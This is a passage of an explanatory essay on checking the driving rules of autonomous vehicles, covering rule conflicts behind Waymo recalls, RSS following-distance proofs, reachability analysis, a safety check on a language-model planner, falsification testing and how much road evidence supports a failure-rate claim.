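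Slowing down makes sense near an unclear shape beside a truck, because the car can still stop later. It is not enough near water that may be deep, because once the car has driven in, the driver or the software may have lost control, and learning the depth is then of little use. The rule "slow down when unsure" therefore needs a second rule for when to stop before going any further.

Waymo doesn't say why the car kept going. Nothing in the report indicates that a rule against stopping in a fast lane kept it from stopping for the flood, though such a rule would be sensible because stopping there is also dangerous. The car may have had no rule that required it to stop.

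The company immediately limited where and when its cars drove. It changed their maps and used weather information to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. This leaves the hard decision unresolved and depends on forecasting where the water will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests the first restrictions were not enough.

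### Why combinations outgrow the rules

A designer might hope to prevent such failures by checking every pair of rules for conflicts. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rules, and the number of groups of three grows with the cube:

pairs of n rules = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

groups of three = n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6

nuTonomy used about 15 rules in 2019, which would form about 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. A full traffic code would need about 200 rules, which would form about 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million groups of three. That is about 13 times as many rules, but 190 times as many pairs and 2,900 times as many groups of three.

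Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. In the delivery truck example, suppose the car must leave the person at the bumper plenty of room, not cross the solid line and avoid blocking the road. It can obey any two of these rules, but not all three. If it waits, it leaves room and respects the line but blocks the road. If it crosses the line, it leaves room and keeps traffic moving. If it squeezes past, it respects the line and keeps traffic moving but passes too close to the person.

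Most combinations of rules never matter. A rule about reversing out of a driveway will hardly ever apply at the same time as one about freeway ramps. Designers can rule out many conflicts by limiting where the car drives, which is in effect what California's ban did. But deciding which combinations to ignore takes judgement, and nobody would have put "staying still for a school bus" and "keeping out of a school bus's way" high on a list of likely conflicts.

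Ranking rules in groups, as Censi and colleagues proposed, hides some of these decisions. If a designer sorts 200 rules into twelve groups of about equal size and ranks the groups, 66 comparisons between groups determine the order of about 18,300 pairs of rules. Hardly anyone will have looked at most of those pairs. A designer might, for example, put yielding to priority vehicles in a high-ranking group because of ambulances, without noticing that the definition also includes school buses.

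A complete check of the rules can go out of date even if the rules stay the same, because they only partly determine the car's behaviour. Before August 2025, Waymo's software may already have ranked keeping out of the way above waiting for the bus, but this mistake would have been harmless as long as the software never classified the car as being in the way. The recall report is consistent with this, though Waymo doesn't confirm it. The new predictions may even have been more accurate on average, but an improvement can still expose an old mistake if it makes a rule apply in situations where it previously didn't.

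Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 loading school buses a day, and the software wrongly concludes in one of every 100,000 encounters that the car is impeding the bus. A car then follows the wrong priority and passes a bus about once every hundred days. If a new release raises the error rate to one in 1,000, this happens about once a day, even though the rules and their ranking have not changed.

An engineer comparing the two versions of the rules would find no difference. The cars' records would be more useful, because they could show that the rule about priority vehicles now determined how cars behaved beside school buses a hundred times as often as before. To notice this early, the company would have to log which rule determined each manoeuvre and separate the figures by situation. One extra case a day would be very hard to see in the fleet's overall total, because cars also yield to city buses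 and ambulances all day.

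## Proofs of safety and the assumptions behind them

Logs can show that a rule has started to fail only after some cars have misbehaved. A mathematical proof can rule out a kind of failure before any car drives, and it covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. But real traffic may not meet those assumptions. This is a problem even for the simplest proof, which concerns how far to stay behind the car in front.

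### A safe following distance

German law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use this formula for it:

safe distance = distance covered while reacting + follower's braking distance − leader's braking distance

The leader's braking distance reduces the gap the follower needs, because the leader keeps moving forward while it brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², and the leader brakes at 8 m/s².

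distance covered while reacting = 10 × 0.5 = 5.00 m

follower's braking distance = 10² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 8.33 m

leader's braking distance = 10² ÷ (2 × 8) = 6.25 m

safe distance = 5.00 + 8.33 − 6.25 ≈ 7.1 m

The German rule of thumb of half the speed in km/h would give 18 metres. The formula's answer depends heavily on its inputs, as changing one at a time shows:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 m |
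| The follower takes 1 second to react | 12.1 m |
| The follower brakes at only 4 m/s² | 11.3 m |
| The leader brakes at 10 m/s² | 8.3 m |
| The leader stops dead, for instance by hitting something | 13.3 m |

If the follower is 7.1 metres behind when the leader brakes at 10 m/s², it hits the leader at about 14 km/h. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to a leader that brakes this hard.

The formula also assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower, which can be false when a driverless car with excellent brakes follows an old lorry. Suppose both travel at 30 m/s, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 6 m/s². The formula then gives a negative distance, which seems to allow driving bumper to bumper. But the lorry starts slowing while the car is still reacting, and the gap shrinks by 3 metres before the car has slowed to the lorry's speed. A car following one metre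 behind would hit the lorry.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built a general model of careful driving around such distances. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and called the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It is their mathematical reading of the duty of care, and it formalises five rules:

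1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if someone fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Their safe distance is longer than the one above because the follower may be speeding up when the leader brakes. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its half-second reaction time, the safe distance increases from 7.1 to 9.1 metres.

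RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The follower then has its reaction time, during which it may do anything except accelerate beyond the assumed limit. After that, it must brake at the assumed rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it comes to a stop, it must not start again while the situation is still dangerous. The proof that it never hits the leader works by induction:

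1. The follower sets off with a safe gap.
2. It cannot hit the leader while the gap is safe, so the situation must become dangerous before any collision.
3. At the moment it becomes dangerous, the gap is still just long enough for the required response to work, because the safe distance was chosen to make this true.
4. The follower therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the leader. When it next has a safe gap, the argument starts again.

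Because the argument repeats indefinitely, the planner only has to respond properly each time the situation becomes dangerous. It does not have to search far ahead for a chain of events that ends in a crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so each responds in whichever direction became unsafe last. Cars in line brake, and cars side by side stop drifting towards each other. Each response only limits how the car may move, so a car surrounded by others can satisfy all its duties by obeying the strictest limits. Adding other rules could make this impossible. For example, if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it would sometimes have to accelerate and brake at once.

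RSS is designed to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Under its rules, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to respond properly. The car can still be in a crash that someone else causes. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on every side, it cannot prevent one of them from steering into it, and it could avoid all such situations only by staying off the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no crashes if everybody followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits.

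### Pedestrians and blind spots

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same method with different limits. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. In one example, a woman is standing in such a street, and the model assumes that she takes half a second to react and that she speeds up and slows down at 2 m/s². She could then move 25 centimetres before reacting and another 25 before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle with a 50-centimetre radius around her. That radius is large enough only if she notices the car and stops, which someone reading a phone might not do.

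In another example, a pedestrian runs along a residential street at 10 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that cars should not enter the runner's path less than 15 metres ahead, but the limits they say they use give a distance of only about 5 metres. If a car pulls out 10 metres ahead of the runner and they collide, the car is responsible under the 15-metre figure, but the runner is responsible under the 5-metre figure.

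A car that had to assume anything might be behind an obstruction could hardly move. RSS therefore lets it rule out "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden car approaching a junction far too fast. RSS also lets a car passing a parked vehicle assume that nobody will jump out from behind that vehicle. The girl in Santa Monica ran out from between queuing cars, so a crash like hers could fall outside RSS's safety guarantee even if the car followed RSS perfectly. A regulator could bring such crashes within the guarantee by requiring cars near schools to allow for a hidden child who runs out.

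On a motorway, the car ahead may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stopped vehicle in the same lane. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that drivers commonly follow much more closely than that. Under RSS, the follower can assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption is wrong, the follower may hit the stopped vehicle. RSS does not hold the follower responsible, and the car that swerved was not in the crash, so nobody is clearly to blame under the model.

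Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values for reaction times, braking and speeds, because these values determine what drivers may expect of one another. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that such safety models need to make about other road users, but does not set their values. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow RSS while one keeps nearly twice as much distance as the other.

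### Objections to RSS

*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that RSS aims to prevent only crashes for which the car would be blamed. As with ranking rules by fault, whoever defines blame greatly influences how the car behaves. One reply is that no car can guarantee more, and *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that a car cannot ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour alone. RSS's fifth rule also requires the car to avoid crashes that others would cause, where it can. But under RSS the car plans this evasive action by assuming that the other driver will carry on as before, so both may swerve into the same space.

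*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) also raises a practical objection, that none of the nine automatic verification tools it examines can express the basic RSS problems, let alone prove anything about them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this objection by using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that cars following RSS in a line do not collide. The method then converts the proven model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. The proof covers only movement along the lane, so it does not address reckless cut-ins, which involve moving sideways.

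According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS describes the motion of cars precisely but does not state its rules in logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions. A proof about motion can show that braking at 6 m/s² is enough, and deontic logic can complement it by showing whether a driver who has priority at a junction must still brake for someone who doesn't give way.

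These replies don't show how to choose the numbers that the proof assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the proof no longer holds if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. But they say that assuming the car could stop instantly would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

### Where a pedestrian could go

Reachability analysis computes every position that a road user could occupy by a given time. Imagine a woman standing at the kerb and a car whose near side will pass 2 metres from her. The analysis works like this:

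1. Begin with everywhere she could be now. If the sensors may be off by 0.2 metres and her body extends 0.3 metres from its centre, she is somewhere inside a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres.
2. Choose a limit on her movement. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, let pedestrians accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s² in their tests.
3. Enlarge the circle over time. Starting from rest, she can cover at most half the acceleration times the square of the time, so the radius is 0.8 metres after one second, 1.7 after two and 3.2 after three.
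4. Compute every position the car could occupy at those times, allowing for small errors in following its trajectory.
5. Check whether the two regions overlap at any time.

If the areas that the car and the woman could occupy never overlap, they cannot collide during the period checked as long as both move within the assumed limits. An overlap means only that the software cannot rule out a collision. The area calculated for the woman must include every place she could reach, even if it also includes some she couldn't.

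Pek and colleagues keep the predicted regions that other vehicles could occupy small by assuming at first that other drivers obey certain rules, such as not reversing along a lane or moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. When a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver alone.

### Keeping a safe stop available

The woman's circle keeps growing, and after ten seconds it would cover the whole street. If a plan had to stay clear of it for that long, the car could hardly ever pass anyone. Pek and colleagues therefore check a shorter plan, which consists of the first part of the planned motion followed by an emergency manoeuvre that leaves the car somewhere safe, usually at a standstill.

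The car accepts a new plan only if the whole combination passes the check. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous plan. That manoeuvre is still safe because the software checked it against everything other people were allowed to do, including whatever they have just done. Usually the car doesn't need it, because by the time it would have to start braking, it has measured the woman's position again, her circle is back to half a metre, and a new plan passes.

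A person can always walk into a stationary car, so a sensible version of this check ignores contact after the car has stopped. How fast may the car then drive past the woman? Suppose its brakes take effect after 0.3 seconds and slow it at 6 m/s², and it must be able to stop before her circle could reach its path. The answer depends on how she is assumed to move:

| Assumed limit on her movement | Radius after 1 s | Radius after 2 s | Highest speed for the car |
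|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at up to 0.6 m/s² | 0.8 m | 1.7 m | 42 km/h |
| Accelerates at up to 2 m/s² | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 20 km/h |
| Moves at up to 3 m/s immediately | 3.5 m | 6.5 m | 4 km/h |

A full analysis would sometimes allow a higher speed, because the car may get past before the pedestrian could reach its path. But the table shows why wide assumptions make a car crawl or stop. Under those in the last row, it crawls past everyone who stands at a kerb. If the pedestrian were 1.3 metres from its path instead of 2, the car could not move at all, because she could step into its path before the brakes took effect.

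Narrow assumptions about how pedestrians move let the car drive normally, but the safety guarantee may fail if someone moves faster than assumed. Suppose a proof assumes that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone would need two and a half seconds to reach a brisk walking pace, which most people manage in a step or two. If the car approaches at 36 km/h and a pedestrian sets off at 2 m/s², she is in its path after 1.3 seconds. Even if the car brakes exactly as planned, it will still be travelling at about 14 km/h when she gets there.

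The same calculation applies to the delivery truck if the car cannot see the space in front of the truck. A designer can place an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the hidden area and let her circle grow. The car then slows down even if its sensors have detected nobody.

Althoff and Dolan had already tried this kind of checking in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020) made the version with fallback plans well known. Its goal was "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic law. In urban scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner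 was unaware of other traffic. The Technical University of Munich (2020), where the work was done, reported that the tests were simulations and that the safety module did not make the car drive worse.

This separation lets manufacturers update a learned planner without repeating the proof. Nobody can verify such a planner directly, but the safety module checks whatever it outputs. Pek and colleagues say their prototype modules have only a few thousand lines of code each, so a company could realistically try to verify them.

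### Checking a language model's driving

Lin and colleagues apply the method to an even less predictable planner, a large language model. Their system, SANDRA, describes the road and nearby vehicles in words and prompts the model for three manoeuvres, ranked best to worst. It translates each into temporal logic. For example, "stop" becomes a requirement that the car eventually comes to a standstill and stays there. Reachability analysis then computes where the car could go while carrying out the manoeuvre and avoiding other road users. If at any moment the car has no possible position, the manoeuvre is unsafe and SANDRA tries the next. If all three fail, it uses an emergency plan.

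In one test, a car was travelling at 7.7 m/s towards a junction with traffic lights in Germany, and the user had told it to "drive faster". The language model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This failed the collision check because, after 2.4 seconds, every position the car could have reached would have overlapped the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. Its second choice, changing lanes at a steady speed, also failed. Its third, slowing down and staying in lane, passed.

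Lin and colleagues also ran SANDRA in a simulator and compared it with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model. They tested two kinds of forecast. One assumed that other vehicles would keep their present velocity, and the other covered everything they might do. They also ran each version with and without three German traffic rules, on safe distance, needless braking and speed limits. These are the results for 30 runs of each version on a crowded four-lane highway:

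| Version | Runs without a collision | Average distance in completed runs | Time in emergency mode | Steps obeying all three rules, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | – | 8.0 |
| SANDRA, single forecast | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% | 10.9 |
| SANDRA, single forecast and traffic rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| SANDRA, all possible movements | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% | 14.1 |
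| SANDRA, all possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% | 20.9 |

Allowing for all possible movements prevented every collision, and the car travelled almost as far as with DiLu. Adding the traffic rules hampered the car more, because it then spent about a quarter of its time in emergency mode. Lin and colleagues explain that most simulations began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake hard to restore the legal distance. Even the best version broke at least one rule in about nine of its thirty steps.

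The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a moving car. GPT-4o, a language model running in the cloud, took 5.56 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels about 56 metres. A small language model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Checking all twelve manoeuvres without a language model was faster than waiting for an answer from one. The safety guarantee does not depend on the language model, so using one is worth the delay only if it ranks the safe manoeuvres well.

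### Searching every case on a grid

Model checking is a way to examine every possible state of a simplified system. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, divide a highway into a grid of cells and time into steps. Their logic can refer to particular vehicles, to neighbouring cells and to what happens later. For example, this formula requires two cars never to share a cell:

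□ @SV ¬POV

SV is the car under test and POV is another vehicle. The sign □ means "at every step", @SV means "in the cell where SV is", and ¬POV means "POV is not there".

The software searches for sequences of positions that satisfy a formula. To check for collisions, an engineer can search for sequences in which the two cars share a cell. If the search finds none, no such collision is possible on that grid within the chosen number of steps.

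The number of sequences grows very quickly. Two cars on a grid of 15 cells can be arranged in 225 ways, so there are about 11.4 million possible sequences of three steps. Most are unrealistic because cars jump across the road. Tulcan and colleagues' best algorithm lets the user rule these out by stating how each vehicle can move. If each car can only stay put or move one cell forward, the number falls to at most 3,600.

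Tulcan and colleagues tested three algorithms on tasks such as following another car, overtaking and joining a line of vehicles. Following a car on a single lane took at most a few hundredths of a second with three cells, but with eighteen cells the fastest algorithm took about 20 seconds. The simplest algorithm exceeded the ten-minute limit on larger problems. Tulcan and colleagues intend the method for work done in advance, such as generating test cases, and note that a car on the road often needs an answer ten times a second.

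A crash can also go undetected in a grid model. If two cars in neighbouring cells drive at each other and swap places in one step, they never share a cell, so the formula holds even though real cars would have collided head-on. An engineer has to add a rule against swapping or forbid that movement in the model.

### Finding contradictions and gaps in advance

Software can also search a rule set for situations in which no action is allowed. Consider these three rules for the delivery truck:

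1. If a person is beside the truck, do not pass it within the lane.
2. Do not cross a solid line unless the oncoming lane is clear.
3. Do not block the road by waiting.

The car can wait, pass within its lane or cross the line. With a person beside the truck, there are four cases to check:

| Line | Oncoming lane | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | Clear | Cross |
| Solid | Occupied | None |
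| Broken | Clear | Cross |
| Broken | Occupied | Cross |

The second row is a contradiction, which the software can report without any information about driving. A designer could resolve it by giving the rule against waiting lower priority. The last row is worse, because the rules permit the car to drive into oncoming traffic. Whoever wrote them mentioned oncoming traffic only in the exception for solid lines and forgot that it matters for broken lines too.

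The software would not detect this gap by itself, because an action is available and no rule forbids it. Someone has to write a separate requirement, such as "never enter an occupied lane", and check whether the rules guarantee it.

Thirty yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations, so engineers use solvers that can rule out large groups of cases at once. Rules about distance and speed are even harder to check, because whether they conflict may depend on how the car is moving.

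Lin and colleagues found such a conflict at the German junction. Slowing down in lane passed the collision check but failed once they added the traffic rules. The car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbade abrupt braking without a reason. A car that starts far enough back can obey both rules, so they would have missed the contradiction if they had checked only well-spaced traffic. SANDRA treats an emergency manoeuvre as a valid reason to brake, so the car could still stop.

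### Checking while the car drives

A runtime monitor checks rules or assumptions while the car is driving. If it can also block or replace an unsafe action, engineers often call it a safety shield, a term also used in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*. The check on fallback plans works this way, comparing each new plan with the latest measurements before the car follows it.

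Monitors can also detect when a proof no longer applies. Suppose the proof assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the monitor measures the car ahead braking at 9 m/s². The car behind may already be too close to avoid a collision, but it can brake at once instead of relying on a following distance that is no longer safe. If the fleet records many such cases, the developer knows that the assumed limit is too low. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its proven model to measure how well simulated driving agrees with that model.

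A monitor's verdict applies only to the futures it checks. Labzhaniia and colleagues acknowledge that their rule checker's verdicts hold only if each surrounding vehicle follows the single forecast made for it. If the checker approves a lane because the vehicle in it is moving steadily, and that vehicle then brakes, the approval no longer holds. The checker can test the situation again, but by then the car may already be committed to the lane.

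The car must also have a safe manoeuvre available when the monitor finds a problem. If the monitor warns of a collision only two seconds ahead and the car needs three seconds to stop, the warning comes too late. Pek and colleagues avoid this by finding and checking an emergency manoeuvre before the car needs it.

### What the proofs leave out

*Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey of safety methods, notes that formal verification depends on a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. Verification also depends on a correct description of the scene. If the software mistakes the person at the truck's bumper for a hand truck that cannot move by itself, the circle never grows and the check approves driving past.

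Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to reduce such errors by using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. If each system failed dangerously in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is valid only if their failures are unrelated. Thick fog or an unusual posture could make both systems fail at the same time, and multiplying the two failure rates would greatly underestimate how often that happens.

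A missing rule is harder to detect, because a proof can succeed without it. The five RSS rules cover how to avoid collisions, not what to do after one. The Cruise car in San Francisco had already hit the woman when it pulled forward with her underneath. Even a flawless proof that the car keeps its distance from others would not have prevented that movement. Someone would have had to think of that situation and write a rule for it.

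## Testing rule sets in simulation and on the road

A test can reveal a situation that the designers overlooked, because it shows what the car does when no rule fits. Most random street scenes are uneventful, so engineers can use falsification, an automated search for a simulated situation in which the system breaks its specification. The search uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one.

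### Searching for failures

Suppose engineers want to test the car at the delivery truck. They describe the scene but leave some values open, such as how far ahead of the car the person steps out, which could be anything from 3 to 20 metres. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The software picks a value from each range.
2. The simulator plays out the scene, with the driving system controlling the car.
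3. The software scores the drive against the rules.
4. It uses the score to pick the next values, mostly near those that gave bad results, while still trying others.

With the illustrative braking figures used earlier, a car travelling at 7.6 m/s needs about 5.6 metres to stop. If the person steps out 12 metres ahead, the car stops with 6.4 metres to spare. At 8 metres, the margin falls to 2.4 metres, so the software tests shorter distances, and at 5 metres the car hits the person.

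Picking values at random would also find this failure quickly, because about 15% of the range leads to a collision. But if a failure occurs only when five separate values each fall in the worst 15% of their ranges, random picking would find it about once in 13,000 runs.

The search will also find crashes that no planner could have prevented, such as a person stepping out 3 metres ahead of a car at that speed. Engineers have to separate these from the real faults, but they should not discard them, since some may show that the car should have been going more slowly.

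### How a ranking steers the search

When a drive breaks several rules, the software needs a single number to tell it which scenes are worth exploring. Chang and colleagues use an "error value". Each broken rule adds two to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. With four strictly ranked rules, the weights are:

| Rule | Rules below it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit a person | 3 | 8 |
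| Keep to the correct side of the road | 2 | 4 |
| Obey the speed limit | 1 | 2 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 1 |

Each rule has twice the weight of the one below it, so breaking one rule always counts for more than breaking every rule below it. A drive that hits a person and breaks no other rule has an error value of 8, while a drive that breaks only the other three rules has an error value of 7. If the software just counted broken rules, it would treat the second drive as three times as bad and spend its time on less serious violations.

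Like any yes-or-no score, the error value doesn't measure how badly the car broke a rule or how close it came to breaking one. The runs at 12 and 8 metres would therefore both score zero, and the search couldn't use the scores to tell which run came closer to a collision. Lower-ranked rules partly make up for this. If the car must also stay 1.5 metres from people, a person stepping out 7 metres ahead leaves a gap of only 1.4 metres, so the error value rises before the search has found any collision.

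When a rulebook doesn't rank two rules relative to each other, the formula still gives more weight to the one with more rules below it, although nobody decided that it matters more.

### Two simulated drivers

Chang and colleagues ran this search on two driving programs, neither of them commercial, in a simulator called MetaDrive. One follows a given path and keeps correcting its steering and speed. The other learned to drive by trial and error in the simulator.

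Each driver faced 200 common scenes, half of them with a pedestrian, and 27 near-accidents. The near-accidents came from collision reports that companies filed with California's DMV. The researchers summarised each report in a paragraph, and a language model turned the paragraph into a simulator program in about 30 seconds, usually with minor corrections by hand. The search tried 30 sets of values for each of these 227 scenes, or 6,810 runs per driver. At about 20 seconds each, the runs would take about 38 hours if run one after another.

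A run counted as a failure if the driver broke at least one rule. The error values below range from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken).

| Scenes | Driver | Runs that failed | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Path-following | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Path-following | 86.4% | 0.124 |
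| Common, with vulnerable road users | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Path-following | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Path-following | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

In these failure rates, a car that briefly crosses a lane boundary counts the same as one that hits a pedestrian. The search was also designed to find failures, so the rates do not estimate how often either driver would break a rule on an ordinary street.

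In near-accidents between vehicles, the learned driver and the path-following driver failed almost equally often, but the learned driver's average error was about half as large, so it must have broken fewer rules or less important ones. In the common scenes, the learned driver had a higher average error and failed more often. Its failure rate was higher by about 20 percentage points in scenes with only vehicles and 11 in scenes with vulnerable road users.

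Chang and colleagues illustrate how failures vary with two runs of the same scene, in which the car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left. In one run, the car fails to yield and the vehicles collide. In the other, it swerves to avoid the collision but leaves its lane and the road. A developer would want to fix both failures but needs the ranking to decide which to fix first.

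### Searching for broken laws

Engineers can use the same kind of search to find traffic law violations. Labzhaniia and colleagues cite LawBreaker, an earlier tool that combines a formal statement of traffic laws with fuzz testing, in which software feeds a system many varied inputs to make it fail.

Many traffic laws are hard to test because they apply only under certain conditions. In its simplest translation, for example, the British rule is that if there is a solid line on the car's side, the car stays on its own side. Every drive along a road without a solid line satisfies this rule, so even a thousand such drives would not show whether the car obeys it when there is one. A useful search must first create the condition and then give the car a reason to break the rule, such as a delivery truck in its lane.

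Any mistake in the translation also affects the search results. The software would report a lawful pass round the truck as an offence if the rule lacked the exception for stationary vehicles, and it would accept the car overtaking a queue at a red light if the exception were too broad. Someone who knows the law therefore has to check the violations the search reports and some of the drives it accepts.

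### What scenario coverage measures

A search explores only the scenes it is given. Chang and colleagues build their common scenes from a short list of attributes, namely what the car is doing, where each other road user is, and what that road user is doing. With two other vehicles and a pedestrian, the list yields 3,232 distinct scenes. They picked 100 of these so that each omitted scene differs from at least one chosen scene in no more than two of its seven attributes. The 100 scenes include every vehicle manoeuvre and every position on the list.

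This covers the list well, but a difference of one or two attributes can matter a great deal. For example, a car that could drive past a pedestrian walking along the pavement can be required to stop if the pedestrian is crossing the street instead.

Pedestrians in these scenes can also only walk along the pavement or cross the street. None of them waits at a truck's bumper, lies in the road, gets off a school bus or raises a hand to stop traffic. A rule set could therefore do well in all 3,232 scenes without having a rule for any of these cases.

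Collision reports add situations that the list lacks, but only ones that have already happened and been recorded. Labzhaniia and colleagues object more broadly that even a large library of test scenarios cannot guarantee coverage, because each scenario is one fixed sequence of events, whereas real traffic can develop in many ways from the same starting point.

Developers could also measure how well tests cover the rules by checking whether every pair of rules has applied at the same moment. Separate tests in which the car waits for a school bus and makes way for an ambulance would cover both features that clashed in Waymo's cars. Both tests could pass, because the fault appeared only when the two features applied together.

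### Simulated and real pedestrians

A simulated pedestrian who crosses the street at a steady pace is easy to avoid. If she walks at 1.4 m/s, the planner can time the car to pass behind her one second after she leaves its path, and in the simulator this works every time. A real pedestrian might take one step past the car's path, notice that she has dropped her keys, turn back and reach the edge of the path just as the car arrives.

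Simulators can also produce crashes that would not happen on a street. If a simulated pedestrian never looks up, she will walk into a car that most real people would have let pass. An engineer who makes the car more cautious to prevent this crash has not addressed the case of a pedestrian who turns back.

One remedy is to replay recordings of real people, but a recorded person cannot react when the simulated car behaves differently from the original one. If the original car stopped and the simulated car creeps forward, the pedestrian still walks across as though it had stopped. Engineers can instead rerun a scene with pedestrians who hesitate, sprint or change direction, to see whether the result changes. If it does, they need evidence about how often real people move in those ways before they can rely on the test.

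A simulator that gives the planner everyone's exact position also cannot show when the cameras would miss someone. In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its driverless taxi service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk said the service was not running later because the company was still trying to avoid running over pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". In a simulator that supplied the kittens' exact positions, the planner would stop for them even if real cameras would miss them.

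### How many clean encounters are enough

On the road, the pedestrians and sensors are real, but developers have to wait for rare events to happen. Let p be the probability that the car fails in a single encounter with a loading school bus. If the encounters are independent, the probability of n clean ones in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n encounters with no failures, we can therefore say:

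95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A run of 3,000 encounters without a failure is evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a rate that high or higher would produce such a run at most one time in twenty. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 630.

Stronger claims take much longer to support, even for a fleet that meets 1,000 loading buses a day:

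| Claimed failure rate | Clean encounters needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days |
| Below 1 in a million | 3,000,000 | More than 8 years |

The same arithmetic applies to miles. A fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a given type of severe crash to support a claim that such crashes happen less than once in 100 million miles. At two million miles a week, the pace of Waymo's fleet in October 2025, that would take almost three years. Even if Cruise's five million miles had been free of serious collisions, they would have supported only a claim of fewer than one per 1.7 million miles.

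Encounters are rarely independent, so the evidence is weaker than the formula implies. If most of the 3,000 buses stopped at the same few places on dry mornings, the result is little evidence of how the car would handle a bus on a dark hill in the rain.

### Starting again after an update

The formula also assumes that p is constant, but a software update can change it. School-bus encounters without a failure before Waymo's August 2025 release were no evidence about the cars that ran the new predictions. A company that meets 1,000 buses a day and updates its software every month would collect only 30,000 encounters per version, so road evidence alone could never support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

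To use evidence from before an update, the company has to argue that the update doesn't change how the car behaves around school buses. It can replay recorded encounters through both versions and compare what the planner does. This is quick and catches many faults, but it misses any that the recorded encounters don't trigger.

It takes just as long to get evidence that a repair has worked. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, but the three incidents of 9 November followed. If the update had done nothing and incidents had continued at the earlier rate of eight in 37 days, there would still have been about a 5% chance of two weeks without one. Waymo therefore needed about two weeks without an incident to have good evidence that the update had helped,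 and much longer to show that it had nearly solved the problem.

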